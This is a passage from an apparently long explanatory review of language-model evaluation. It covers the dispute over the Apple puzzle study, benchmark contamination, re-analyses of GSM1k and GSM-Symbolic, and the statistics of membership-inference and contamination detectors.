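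A smaller concern is that the Apple team analysed only answers in the requested format and did not report how many it removed. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at eight disks was 18.2%, which is impossible with 25 answers but fits four correct out of 22. If the team removed three failures, accuracy over all 25 would be 16%, so any bias from this filtering probably favoured the models slightly.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models know the standard method, which appears in many textbooks. But the Apple team were testing whether a model can carry out the steps itself, and a program leaves that work to the computer.

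### Puzzles without a solution

Lawsen is right that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, but puzzles with six or more pairs can't be solved with three seats. Every answer to those puzzles scored zero, including any that correctly called the puzzle impossible. They removed these puzzles from the revised paper. This hardly changes their main finding for River Crossing, because the models were mostly failing at three pairs already and the impossible puzzles only added zeros to the end of the curve.

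Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and running each one ten times. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs, but these had a four-seat boat, which makes them easy. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and this repeats until everyone is over. Actors always stay with their agents, so they never risk breaking the safety rule, and 100 pairs take 197 nearly identical crossings. The model did worst with three seats and four or five pairs, where few sequences of moves are safe.

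This result shows that a model can write a list of about 200 moves without a mistake, so length alone does not cause failure. It does not show why the models in the Apple study failed at three pairs, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was not one of them.

### Failures that the limits do not explain

The best evidence for the refutation is that the mistakes came early, before the models were near any output limit. In the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 of 1,023 moves. With eight disks, it came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

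Failures on the short puzzles are also hard to explain by accumulated slips. A model that makes 99.9% of its moves correctly would solve an 11-move River Crossing puzzle 99% of the time. A 10% success rate would require an accuracy of about 81% per move. At that rate, the model is failing to find legal moves rather than making occasional slips in a long list.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested whether shorter outputs would help Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi, by asking for a few moves at a time from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is good evidence against output length as the cause, but it doesn't show whether reasoning broke down or the error rate stayed constant. If each move has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 255 moves is the same whether the model writes them in one answer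 or in 50.

The Apple team also put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Critics objected that the models already knew this algorithm, so supplying it could not help. Shojaee and colleagues responded by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, again without improvement. But the algorithm they supplied was a search that tries each possible move and backs up at dead ends. A model following it still has to explore many wrong paths, so this test is weak evidence of whether models can follow a fixed list of steps.

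Finally, the team ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. It still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine, which rules out random token choice as the main cause. A constant error rate remains possible, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

### Is the error rate constant?

The simplest calculation assumes a constant error rate per move, so the first mistake should come at about the same point in puzzles of every size, as long as the list of moves is long enough. Nearly all eight-disk answers in the Apple study failed, typically around move 40. If half of all answers go wrong by move 40 whatever the size, about 42% should go wrong within the 31 moves of a five-disk puzzle. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost all of the five-disk puzzles, so its error rate per move must have been higher in the larger puzzle.

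The Apple team found it puzzling that models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10 disks. This is weaker evidence, because the timing of the first mistake varies a lot by chance. At a constant 1% error rate per move, 39% of first mistakes come within the first 50 moves and 37% come after move 100.

Igbinedion and colleagues report accuracies that allow another check. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 61% of eight-disk puzzles, which implies an error rate of 0.19% per move. At that rate it should solve 89% at six disks, 14% at ten and 0.04% at 12. The reported figures are 95%, 22% and 4%, so accuracy is higher than predicted at six disks and falls toward zero more slowly at ten and 12. These figures are only a rough guide, because many of the paper's accuracies are impossible with the 30 problems per size it describes. It also reports 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at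 12 disks, although by its count a full answer would take about 102,000 tokens and the limit was 64,000.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran a cleaner experiment. They kept the puzzle at ten disks and asked for only the first c moves, so that only the length changed. They also shuffled the disks' labels, so that a memorized solution would not work, and supplied a rule that gives each move directly. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. A constant, independent error rate per token fitted their data poorly. A formula in which small errors in the model's attention build up over the length of the text until they cross a threshold fitted well. Under that formula, accuracy stays near 100% at first and then falls as a power of the length, more slowly than the exponential fall from a constant error rate.

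Their experiment confirms the Apple team's observation that supplying the method does not prevent the collapse, but supports a different explanation. The models could identify the correct action at each step but became less reliable as the text grew. The evidence for the exact mechanism is weaker, since two versions of the formula fitted the data about equally well, despite different assumptions about how errors add up.

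The most direct test of a constant error rate would take all the answers that are still correct at a given move and count how many go wrong in the next ten. If the rate is constant, that share should be the same at every point in the list and for every number of disks. The Apple team recorded the first wrong move of each failed answer, so their data could show whether this holds. It would also help to know what kind of mistake came first. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the optimal strategy and makes them write the position after every move, which separates choosing a wrong move from losing track of the disks.

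### What later models can show

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's, at increasing levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi; Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the models that failed. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did best on River Crossing. The researchers argue that true algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But they also give the formula for a constant error rate, which produces a sharp collapse too, so an abrupt fall doesn't show which kind of reasoning a model uses.

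The Apple team made a specific claim, that certain models failed at certain puzzle sizes, and a general one, that current methods may face a fundamental barrier. If a newer model built by similar methods solves larger puzzles, this counts against the general claim but has no bearing on whether the earlier models failed.

Finding out whether the Apple team misjudged Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1 requires retesting those models under better conditions. Igbinedion and colleagues retested both, but with a different prompt. DeepSeek-R1 solved 29% of eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% in the Apple study, a gap that chance could easily produce in such small samples. At ten disks, DeepSeek-R1 solved 5% and Claude solved 8%. If those figures are right, both models did decline steeply in the range the Apple team reported, but they had not quite reached zero.

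## Fresh and rewritten questions as tests for memorization

The Apple team used puzzles partly because models might have memorized benchmark questions. Other critics test for memorization directly by giving a model new questions in the style of an old benchmark, or the old questions with different names and numbers, and comparing the scores. If the model does worse on the new versions, they conclude that part of its old score came from memory. But a score can also fall because of how the critics chose the questions, or because the new questions are harder.

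### How much contamination can raise a score

Contamination, or test material in the training data, is hard to avoid because developers train models on huge collections of web text, and popular benchmarks are on the web. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit that found significant contamination in over 16% of the MMLU exam for Meta's 2023 model Llama 2. The developers of GPT-3 had flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as possibly contaminated. These figures measure overlap between the test and the training data, not its effect on scores.

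*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured this by contaminating a model on purpose. The researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus six entire benchmarks, each repeated three times. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, 10.8 points above the clean copy's 42.5%. On the 2025 AIME mathematics test, the clean copy scored 21.7% and the contaminated copy 40%, but on another mathematics contest they scored the same. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%.

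Even after three training passes over the test, the contaminated model failed almost half of the questions. A contaminated model may therefore lose only a few points on new questions, so a study needs to measure small differences accurately to detect the drop.

Less exposure may also have a detectable effect. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes small models whose training data contained a mathematics test set. A single copy was enough to push their loss on the test below the level that unseen text would allow. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to large ones. Models that can search the web may also find the answers online during the test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this search-time contamination and notes that it can inflate scores even on a benchmark that was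 clean when built.

### Rewriting only the solved questions

To check whether a model's right answers came from memory, a critic might rewrite the questions the model got right and test it again. The model's score on the originals is 100% by construction, so every mistake on the rewritten versions looks like a sign of memorization.

But models choose their words partly at random, so some of the right answers were lucky. Suppose the model's chance of success varies across questions according to a Beta(8, 2) distribution, the same family used for the ImageNet photos, with a mean of 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. Each observed success adds one to the first parameter, so the model's chances on the questions it solved follow Beta(9, 2), with a mean of 9/11, or about 82%. Even if the rewritten questions are exactly as hard as the originals and the model has memorized nothing, its score will fall from 100%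 to about 82% on average.

The same error can make a model look better than it is. Each failure adds one to the second parameter, so the model's success rates on the questions it failed follow Beta(8, 3), with a mean of 8/11, or 73%. If developers let the model retry only those questions, it will answer 73% of them correctly, even if it can't notice its own mistakes. Its total score rises from 80% to about 95% because someone used the answer key to choose which answers to replace. If it retried every question and its second answers counted, the score would stay at 80%.

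The size of the effect depends on how much the questions differ. In each row below, the model's average accuracy is 80%.

| Chance of success across questions | Accuracy on questions solved once before | Accuracy on questions failed once before |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every question | 80% | 80% |
| Moderate spread, Beta(8, 2) | 82% | 73% |
| Wide spread, Beta(0.8, 0.2) | 90% | 40% |
| Always right on 80% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 100% | 0% |

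The control is to also rerun the original questions. If the model scores 82% on the rerun originals and 74% on the rewritten versions, memory can account for at most 8 points of the 26-point drop from 100%.

This control fails if the model always picks its most probable next token, because it will then give nearly the same answers to the originals every time. The luck then comes from the wording, since some questions happen to have phrasing or numbers that suit the model, and a rewrite removes that advantage. A safer design is to rewrite every question, whether or not the model solved it, and compare the totals. In the Beta(8, 2) example, the losses on solved questions cancel the gains on failed ones, so the total stays at 80%.

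### GSM1k, a fresh test set

The two best-known studies of memorization in school mathematics avoid this error because neither compares scores only on solved questions. Both start from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, including a test set of 1,319. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of new problems that people wrote without help from AI.

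The writers saw three GSM8K problems and had to produce a new one that took the same number of steps. Other workers then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem whose answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed. After a further quality check, the team discarded some of the remaining problems so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

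The step count was a rough estimate, so the matching could in principle have gone wrong as it did for the rebuilt ImageNet test. Zhang and colleagues ran several checks on difficulty:

- Workers who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen workers solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes.
- GPT-2, which is too old to have seen GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

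These checks rule out a large difference in difficulty but not one of a few points. The margin of error on the fourteen workers' difference is about 0.8 problems, and GPT-2 scored below 1% on both sets, so its score could hardly have dropped on a harder set. Discarding problems on which two people disagreed may also have made the new set easier by removing confusing ones, and an easier set would hide some memorization.

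An earlier version of the paper reported drops of up to 13 points, and a later one reported drops of up to 8. The gap for Xwin-Math-13B, a model tuned for mathematics, fell from 10.2 points to 6.4. Phi-3, a Microsoft model, had a gap of almost 10 points in the earlier version, while the four Phi-3 models in the later results had gaps of 1.1 to 4.4. Between the versions, the team raised the limit on answer length from 256 tokens to 1,000. Cut-off answers, as in the puzzle dispute, may explain part of the change, but the set of questions also shrank from 1,250 to 1,205.

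These are some of the later results. The z-score is the gap divided by its standard error.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap in points | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
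| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 | −2.5 |

At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between scores on a set of 1,319 questions and one of 1,205 is √(0.16/1,319 + 0.16/1,205), or 1.6 points. A model's scores on two equally hard sets will therefore often differ by up to 3.1 points through chance alone. Of the 63 models in the full results, 17 scored lower on the new questions by more than chance would usually produce, and two scored higher by that much. The paper describes its p-values as two-tailed, but they match one-tailed tests, which make more of the differences look significant.

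Testing 63 models can also produce some small p-values by chance. A standard correction, the Holm-Bonferroni method, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. Only the first three models in the table pass, while Cohere's Command and Xwin-Math-13B narrowly fail.

The overall pattern is stronger evidence than any one model's result. Of the 63 models, 52 did worse on GSM1k, and the average drop across all 63 was 2.1 points. But every model answered the same two sets of questions, so if the new set was slightly harder, it would have lowered many scores together. The 52 drops are therefore not independent evidence. The best argument against this explanation is that the strongest models of the time showed almost no gap. That argument is not conclusive, because stronger models may also cope better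 with a small increase in difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that some model families had partly memorized GSM8K but could still reason. Math-Shepherd solved 75% of problems that it could not have seen. They also found that models that assign a higher probability to GSM8K's text tend to have larger gaps, though the correlation was modest (0.36). The open training data of the Llemma models contained a few GSM8K problems, and those models had hardly any gap. Conversely, developers can fit a model to a benchmark without training on its problems, for example by training on similar ones or by keeping the version that scores best.

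### GSM-Symbolic and its re-analysis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 randomly chosen GSM8K test questions into templates in which names and numbers could vary. They generated 50 versions of each question, giving 50 sets of 100 questions. The 25 models they tested scored about 5 points lower on average on these sets than on the original 100 questions. The team suggested contamination as one explanation, and hypothesized more broadly that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning".

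The team tested each model's drop by comparing its scores on the 50 new sets with its original score, and found most drops highly significant. This test treats the original score as exact. Google's Gemma2-9B, for example, scored 87% on the original questions and averaged 79.1% on the new sets, with a standard deviation of 3 points between sets. The average of 50 sets is uncertain by only about 0.4 points, so the 7.9-point gap looks highly significant. But the 87% comes from 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

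In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) repeated the comparison with a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. Only four of the 25 models had significantly different scores. Gemma-7B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 did worse on the rewritten questions, and Llama 3 8B did better.

Two of these four results look unreliable. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' results, Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version have the same score on the rewritten questions, 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share a score, 74.6%, after scoring 61% and 74% on the originals. Somebody probably copied one row into another. That would leave Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with drops of 11.6 and 11.5 points. Their p-values are between .01 and .03, so neither drop is significant after correcting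 for 25 models, which requires a p-value of about .002.

Mirzadeh and colleagues agree that their results are not significant under the assumptions of this re-analysis, but reply that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

### Paired tests

The re-analysis may be too strict, because it treats the original and rewritten questions as unrelated samples. Each rewritten question has the same structure as its original, so if one is hard for a model, the other probably is too. A paired test accounts for this by using only the questions on which the result changed.

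Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 original questions and 74 of the rewritten ones. Treated as separate samples, the scores differ by 6 points with a standard error of about 6, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But suppose six questions went from right to wrong and none went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of all six going the same way would be 2/64, a p-value of about .03. If instead 20 questions went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right, the p-value would be about .39. The totals are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires question-by-question results, and Mirzadeh and colleagues published only totals.

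Their totals allow a rough substitute, similar to the permutation test for the hot hand. If the original questions are typical of their templates, the original score should look like one more draw from the scores on the 50 rewritten sets. Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 3.3 standard deviations higher on the originals than on the average rewritten set, which is borderline significant after correcting for 25 models. Gemma2-9B's gap of 2.6 standard deviations is not significant after that correction.

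Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the rewritten questions, so Ivanova and colleagues also ran a paired test across models. They kept one model from each of seven families, because closely related models aren't separate evidence. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the seven differences by size and calculates how often random signs would give such a lopsided result. The p-value was .047 with the largest model of each family and .078 with the smallest, which is weak evidence of a real drop. All seven models also answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be easy versions of their templates, all seven would have scored lower on the rewritten questions.

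Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models to obtain question-level data. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, and they estimated uncertainty by resampling whole templates 2,000 times. Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the rewritten questions when tested one at a time. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests, so some of the drops are probably real. Llama 3 8B was among the eight, although the published results showed it gaining 13.6 points. This discrepancy supports the suspicion of a copying error.

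### When the new questions are harder

A real drop in scores on rewritten questions can occur because the new questions are harder rather than because the model memorized the originals. This problem arises in a dispute over letter puzzles, in which abcd changes to abce and the solver has to change ijkl in the same way, to ijkm. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that GPT-3 did better overall on such puzzles than 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Lewis and Mitchell point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that the "correct" answers were the ones Webb and colleagues favoured by their own intuition.

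*Response* (2023) tested whether GPT-3 was reciting its training data by changing the order of the alphabet in the puzzles and by using larger steps between letters. GPT-3 did worse on the changed puzzles, and GPT-4 also struggled. Lewis and Mitchell obtained similar results.

But the altered puzzles also require a solver to locate a letter in the new alphabet and count from it. In an alphabet that begins x, l, k, w, b, for example, the letter two steps after k is b. Suppose a model works out the right analogy 90% of the time and then counts correctly 70% of the time. It will solve 63% of the altered puzzles, 27 percentage points below its score on the ordinary ones, even if it has memorized nothing.

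Webb and colleagues made this argument in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) and tested it by letting GPT-4 run code to do the counting. When it could run code, GPT-4 solved the altered puzzles about as well as people. Without code, it did much worse. Since the puzzles were deliberately unfamiliar, memory cannot explain the success with code, so GPT-4's drop on the altered puzzles is poor evidence of memorization. The experiment is weaker support for the original claim about what GPT-3 could do unaided, because it gave GPT-4 a tool and does not show why GPT-3 failed.

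The rewritten school problems have a similar flaw, because many contain larger numbers. In one template about toys, the original answer was 14, but the rewritten versions allowed only answers from 85 to 200. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often two models would get all three of the template's sums right. With numbers closer to the original ones, Phi-3.5-mini's estimated success rate rose from 82.1% to 86.6%. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole 5.9-point drop on the benchmark. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates come from one template, which may not be typical.

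Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the size of the numbers and concluded that their range did not grow significantly. Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found a clear shift towards larger ones. When they allowed for this shift, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

Changing only the names barely lowered the scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. This could be because larger numbers make the problems harder. It could also be because of memorization, since a memorized answer stays correct when the names change but not when the numbers do.

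Scores dropped most on GSM-NoOp, a version that adds an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 190 kiwis, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average", and two models subtracted the five. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on the rewritten questions without such remarks and 63.1% with them. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on the original questions.

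*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) questions whether the remarks were really irrelevant. Since Apple had not released the NoOp questions, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, and GPT-4o's score dropped by almost the same amount as in the original study. They then had GPT-5.5 remove every question with a remark that might reasonably affect the answer, such as a remark about a store's earlier prices. This left only 117 of 945 questions. On these, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0 to 2 points lower than without the remarks, and the difference was not significant.

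The filter may have introduced a selection bias in the models' favour. A language model decided which remarks were misleading, and it probably misreads the same remarks as the models under test. If so, it removed the questions they were most likely to get wrong. The drops were still close to zero with Claude Opus 4.6 as the auditor, which kept 36% of the questions, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. A group of people solving the same questions would be a better check than either model on which remarks are ambiguous, although the kiwi problem is not hard to interpret.

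### Memorization after the controls

Długosz and colleagues went further than any earlier re-analysis in ruling out other explanations, and still found two models whose drop looks like memorization. They retested their eight models with four other prompts. Two of these asked for worked solutions in a different style, and two asked for computer code, so that the computer would do the arithmetic. The results differed between models:

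- Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote code, which points to weak arithmetic.
- Gemma-2B's drop disappeared when the prompt made it list the given quantities first. The researchers think it struggled to keep track of which number belonged to which object.
- Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, a Mistral model for mathematics, dropped only with the standard prompt, and large numbers explained little or none of the drop.

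The researchers could find no explanation for the results of Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral except patterns learned in training. This argument by elimination has gaps. The researchers concede that the models might just be very sensitive to formatting. With only 100 original questions, a drop can also lose statistical significance under a new prompt even if it persists. And the count of eight is from before any correction for testing 20 models. The evidence makes memorization the most likely explanation for these two models, but it does not support a general claim that language models cannot reason.

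All the models in that study had 27 billion parameters or fewer. Stronger models lose little on rewritten questions. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' own results, GPT-4o scored 95% on the originals and 94.9% on the rewritten versions, and OpenAI's o1-mini did slightly better on the rewritten ones. o1-preview fell from 96% to 92.7%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* treats the benchmark as saturated by early 2026, so it can no longer reveal much about newer models.

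Newer models may still have memorized parts of older tests. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could guess a hidden answer option far more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. A model can't deduce the exact wording of a wrong option from the question, so these models had probably seen the options before. The guessing test does not measure how much this memorization raises their scores.

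## Detecting contamination from model outputs and from dates

A lower score on fresh or rewritten questions is only indirect evidence of memorization. Researchers can also examine how a model responds to the original questions, or compare its scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Both approaches need comparison questions that the model has not seen but that are otherwise similar, because other differences can make a clean model look contaminated.

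### High probability as a sign of exposure

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied membership inference, which means determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data just by querying the model. Training a language model makes its training text more probable, so the usual clue that a text may have been in its training data is that the model gives it an unusually high probability.

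A model can easily predict some text, such as standard legal wording, even without having trained on it. A simple detector called zlib accounts for this by comparing the model's loss on a text with the text's compressed size, because predictable text also compresses well.

Every detector needs a cutoff, which sets its sensitivity (the share of seen texts it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of unseen texts it flags). Measuring the false-positive rate requires similar text that the model has certainly not seen. Few developers publish their training data, so researchers often use text written after the training data ends, which may be less similar because it is newer.

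### Detectors that never query the model

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed how much the difference in dates between seen and unseen text matters. WikiMIA, a popular test of detectors, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as seen text and pages from after the start of 2023 as unseen text. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best published detector caught 43.2% of the seen pages. The paper's "blind" detector, which looked only at which words a page contained and never queried a language model, caught 94.7%. Even a rule that checked whether a page mentioned any date from 2023 or later caught 52.3%.

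Blind detectors beat the best published results on all eight test collections in the study, though sometimes narrowly. One collection kept the dates close by comparing scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best published detector caught 2.5% of the seen papers and a blind detector caught 2.7%. Das and colleagues cite the rebuilt ImageNet test as an earlier example of how hard it is to create a second dataset that matches the first.

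These results show that the tests could not tell memorization from age, though they do not prove that the published detectors ignore memorization. A refutation that relies on such a detector can therefore understate its false-positive rate. Suppose a critic sets the cutoff so that a detector flags 5% of texts from 2025, and then runs it on a benchmark from 2021. The model may predict 2021 text better because its training data contains so much text from that period. The detector could then flag far more than 5% of the benchmark questions even if none of them were in the training data.

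*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that no choice of comparison text can establish the false-positive rate of a test for whether a model was trained on a given text. That would require knowing how the same model would treat the text if it had not been in the training data, and nobody can retrain a large commercial model to find out. Even unpublished drafts of the same text are a poor comparison. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been equally likely. A model that had never seen the novels would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web is full of reviews and discussions of the books.

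"Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data" accepts three kinds of evidence as sound: a random string that the publisher hides in the text, a statistical watermark in the wording, and the ability to make a model reproduce a long passage word for word. For the first kind, suppose the publisher picks one of 1,000 possible strings at random and checks whether a model later ranks it among the ten most probable of the 1,000. The false-positive rate is at most 1%, however the model behaves, because only ten strings can be in its top ten.

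Their argument limits what can be proved, but a researcher who doubts a benchmark score may accept weaker evidence. In practice, the detectors' usefulness depends on how much information they provide.

### What newer detectors achieve

Researchers usually summarize a detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random text the model saw in training than to a random text it didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

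In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) ask a model to predict words in a document, first with the document alone and then with a few others from the same dataset placed before it. The extra documents usually improve predictions on unseen text but more often disrupt them on memorized text. Across 11 open models, the method separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.95, while earlier methods that also used only a model's outputs scored 0.56 to 0.73. However, all the unseen datasets were newer than the models' training data. Lau and colleagues argue that a difference in dates would not easily explain why relevant context makes predictions worse.

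A test of a similar method, CoDeC, gives some reason for doubt. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested it with four model sizes on four text collections, each with one part that was in the models' training data and one that was not. CoDeC flagged all 32 cases, although half should have been clean. It seems to detect whether a model knows a kind of text, not whether it has seen particular documents. This matters for benchmarks such as GSM8K, which has practice questions that developers may legitimately train on. A model trained only on those could be wrongly flagged as having seen the test. The paper also compared three leading methods on 25 models, and only 201 of the 335 verdicts were correct.

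*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) removed the date problem by using a family of models with public training data. It matched seen and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A blind detector had an AUC of 0.50, as expected if the matching worked. The best of 18 real detectors averaged 0.68, and one of the two that reached this score was the simple zlib method. The models therefore do show traces of their training data, but the signal is weak. Deliberately mismatching the texts moved the same detectors' AUCs by up to 0.42, more than twice the best detectors' 0.18 margin over the blind detector. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki and Kanoulas, 2026) separately compared methods that use only a model's answers and found AUCs of about 0.5 on several models.

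A weak signal can still add up over many questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the number of questions needed for 80% power:

m ≈ (2.49/(α × e))²

Here α is the share of questions that the model has seen, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen text, measured in standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.68 corresponds to an e of about 0.66. Detecting that a model has seen 20% of a benchmark then takes about 355 questions, but detecting 5% takes about 5,700. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a test could easily find "no evidence of contamination" even if the model had seen a tenth of them. The formula is only a rough guide, since its sample sizes were off in all nine of the researchers' trials that had passed their validity checks.

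### How many flagged questions the model has seen

Even a good detector can produce many false alarms if most questions are unseen. Suppose a model has seen 200 of 1,000 benchmark questions, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. It flags 180 of the 200 seen questions and 80 of the 800 unseen ones, so 69% of its 260 flags are correct. If the model had seen only 50 questions, the detector would flag 45 of them and 95 others, and only 32% of its flags would be correct.

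This detector is also much better than any that Shi and colleagues found on matched text. A detector with an AUC of 0.68, bell-shaped scores and the same 10% false-positive rate would have a sensitivity of about 27%, and the model would have seen only 40% of the flagged questions. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes limiting the share of flags that are false, instead of the false-positive rate.

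If a detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate are known, the share of seen questions can be estimated by subtracting the false-positive rate from the share flagged, then dividing by the difference between sensitivity and the false-positive rate. In the example of 200 seen questions, this gives (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20, which is correct. But if the true false-positive rate on old text were 20% instead of 10%, the same 260 flags would give an estimate of only about 9%. Calibrating a detector on newer text can therefore more than double the apparent contamination.

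### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that does not need unseen text. It uses the order of the questions in a benchmark file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to give the published order the highest probability than any other order, but a model that has memorized the file may give the published order a higher probability.

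The test is a permutation test, like the one for streaks in basketball. An auditor might shuffle the questions 99 times and measure the probability the model assigns to each version. If the published order is more probable than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100, because without contamination the published order would be equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The false-positive guarantee is exact, and differences in date or topic cannot affect the result because every version contains the same questions. The number of shuffles limits how low the p-value can go, so the researchers also built a faster version that compares orders within 50 blocks of questions and combines the results, but its false-positive guarantee is only approximate.

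To measure the contamination test's power, researchers put ten test sets into the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, but none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, the detection threshold was around four copies.

They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, was 0.001, which is borderline after correcting for the number of tests. The guarantee fails if the published order is not random. The test flagged 14 parts of the MMLU exam in models that could not have seen it, so the researchers excluded those parts.

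The test misses several kinds of contamination:

- a file that appeared only once in the training data
- copies with the questions in another order
- paraphrased questions, or solutions posted one at a time
- the sources that the benchmark's builders used, such as Wikipedia articles

Some contamination tests need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Benchmark builders can add a watermark before release so that contamination can be detected later. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), the detected signal was stronger when the training data contained more copies of the benchmark and when the model's score rose more.

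### Scores before and after a cutoff

Another approach compares a model's scores on questions from before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. If the model does worse on the later questions, it may have memorized some of the earlier ones. But the later questions may also be harder.

A control model whose training data ends before either question set was published can separate contamination from a change in difficulty. Suppose the suspect model falls from 70% on the old questions to 55% on the new ones, while the control falls from 60% to 50%. Contamination can't explain the control's 10-point drop, so that drop measures the change in difficulty and leaves 5 of the suspect model's 15 points unexplained.

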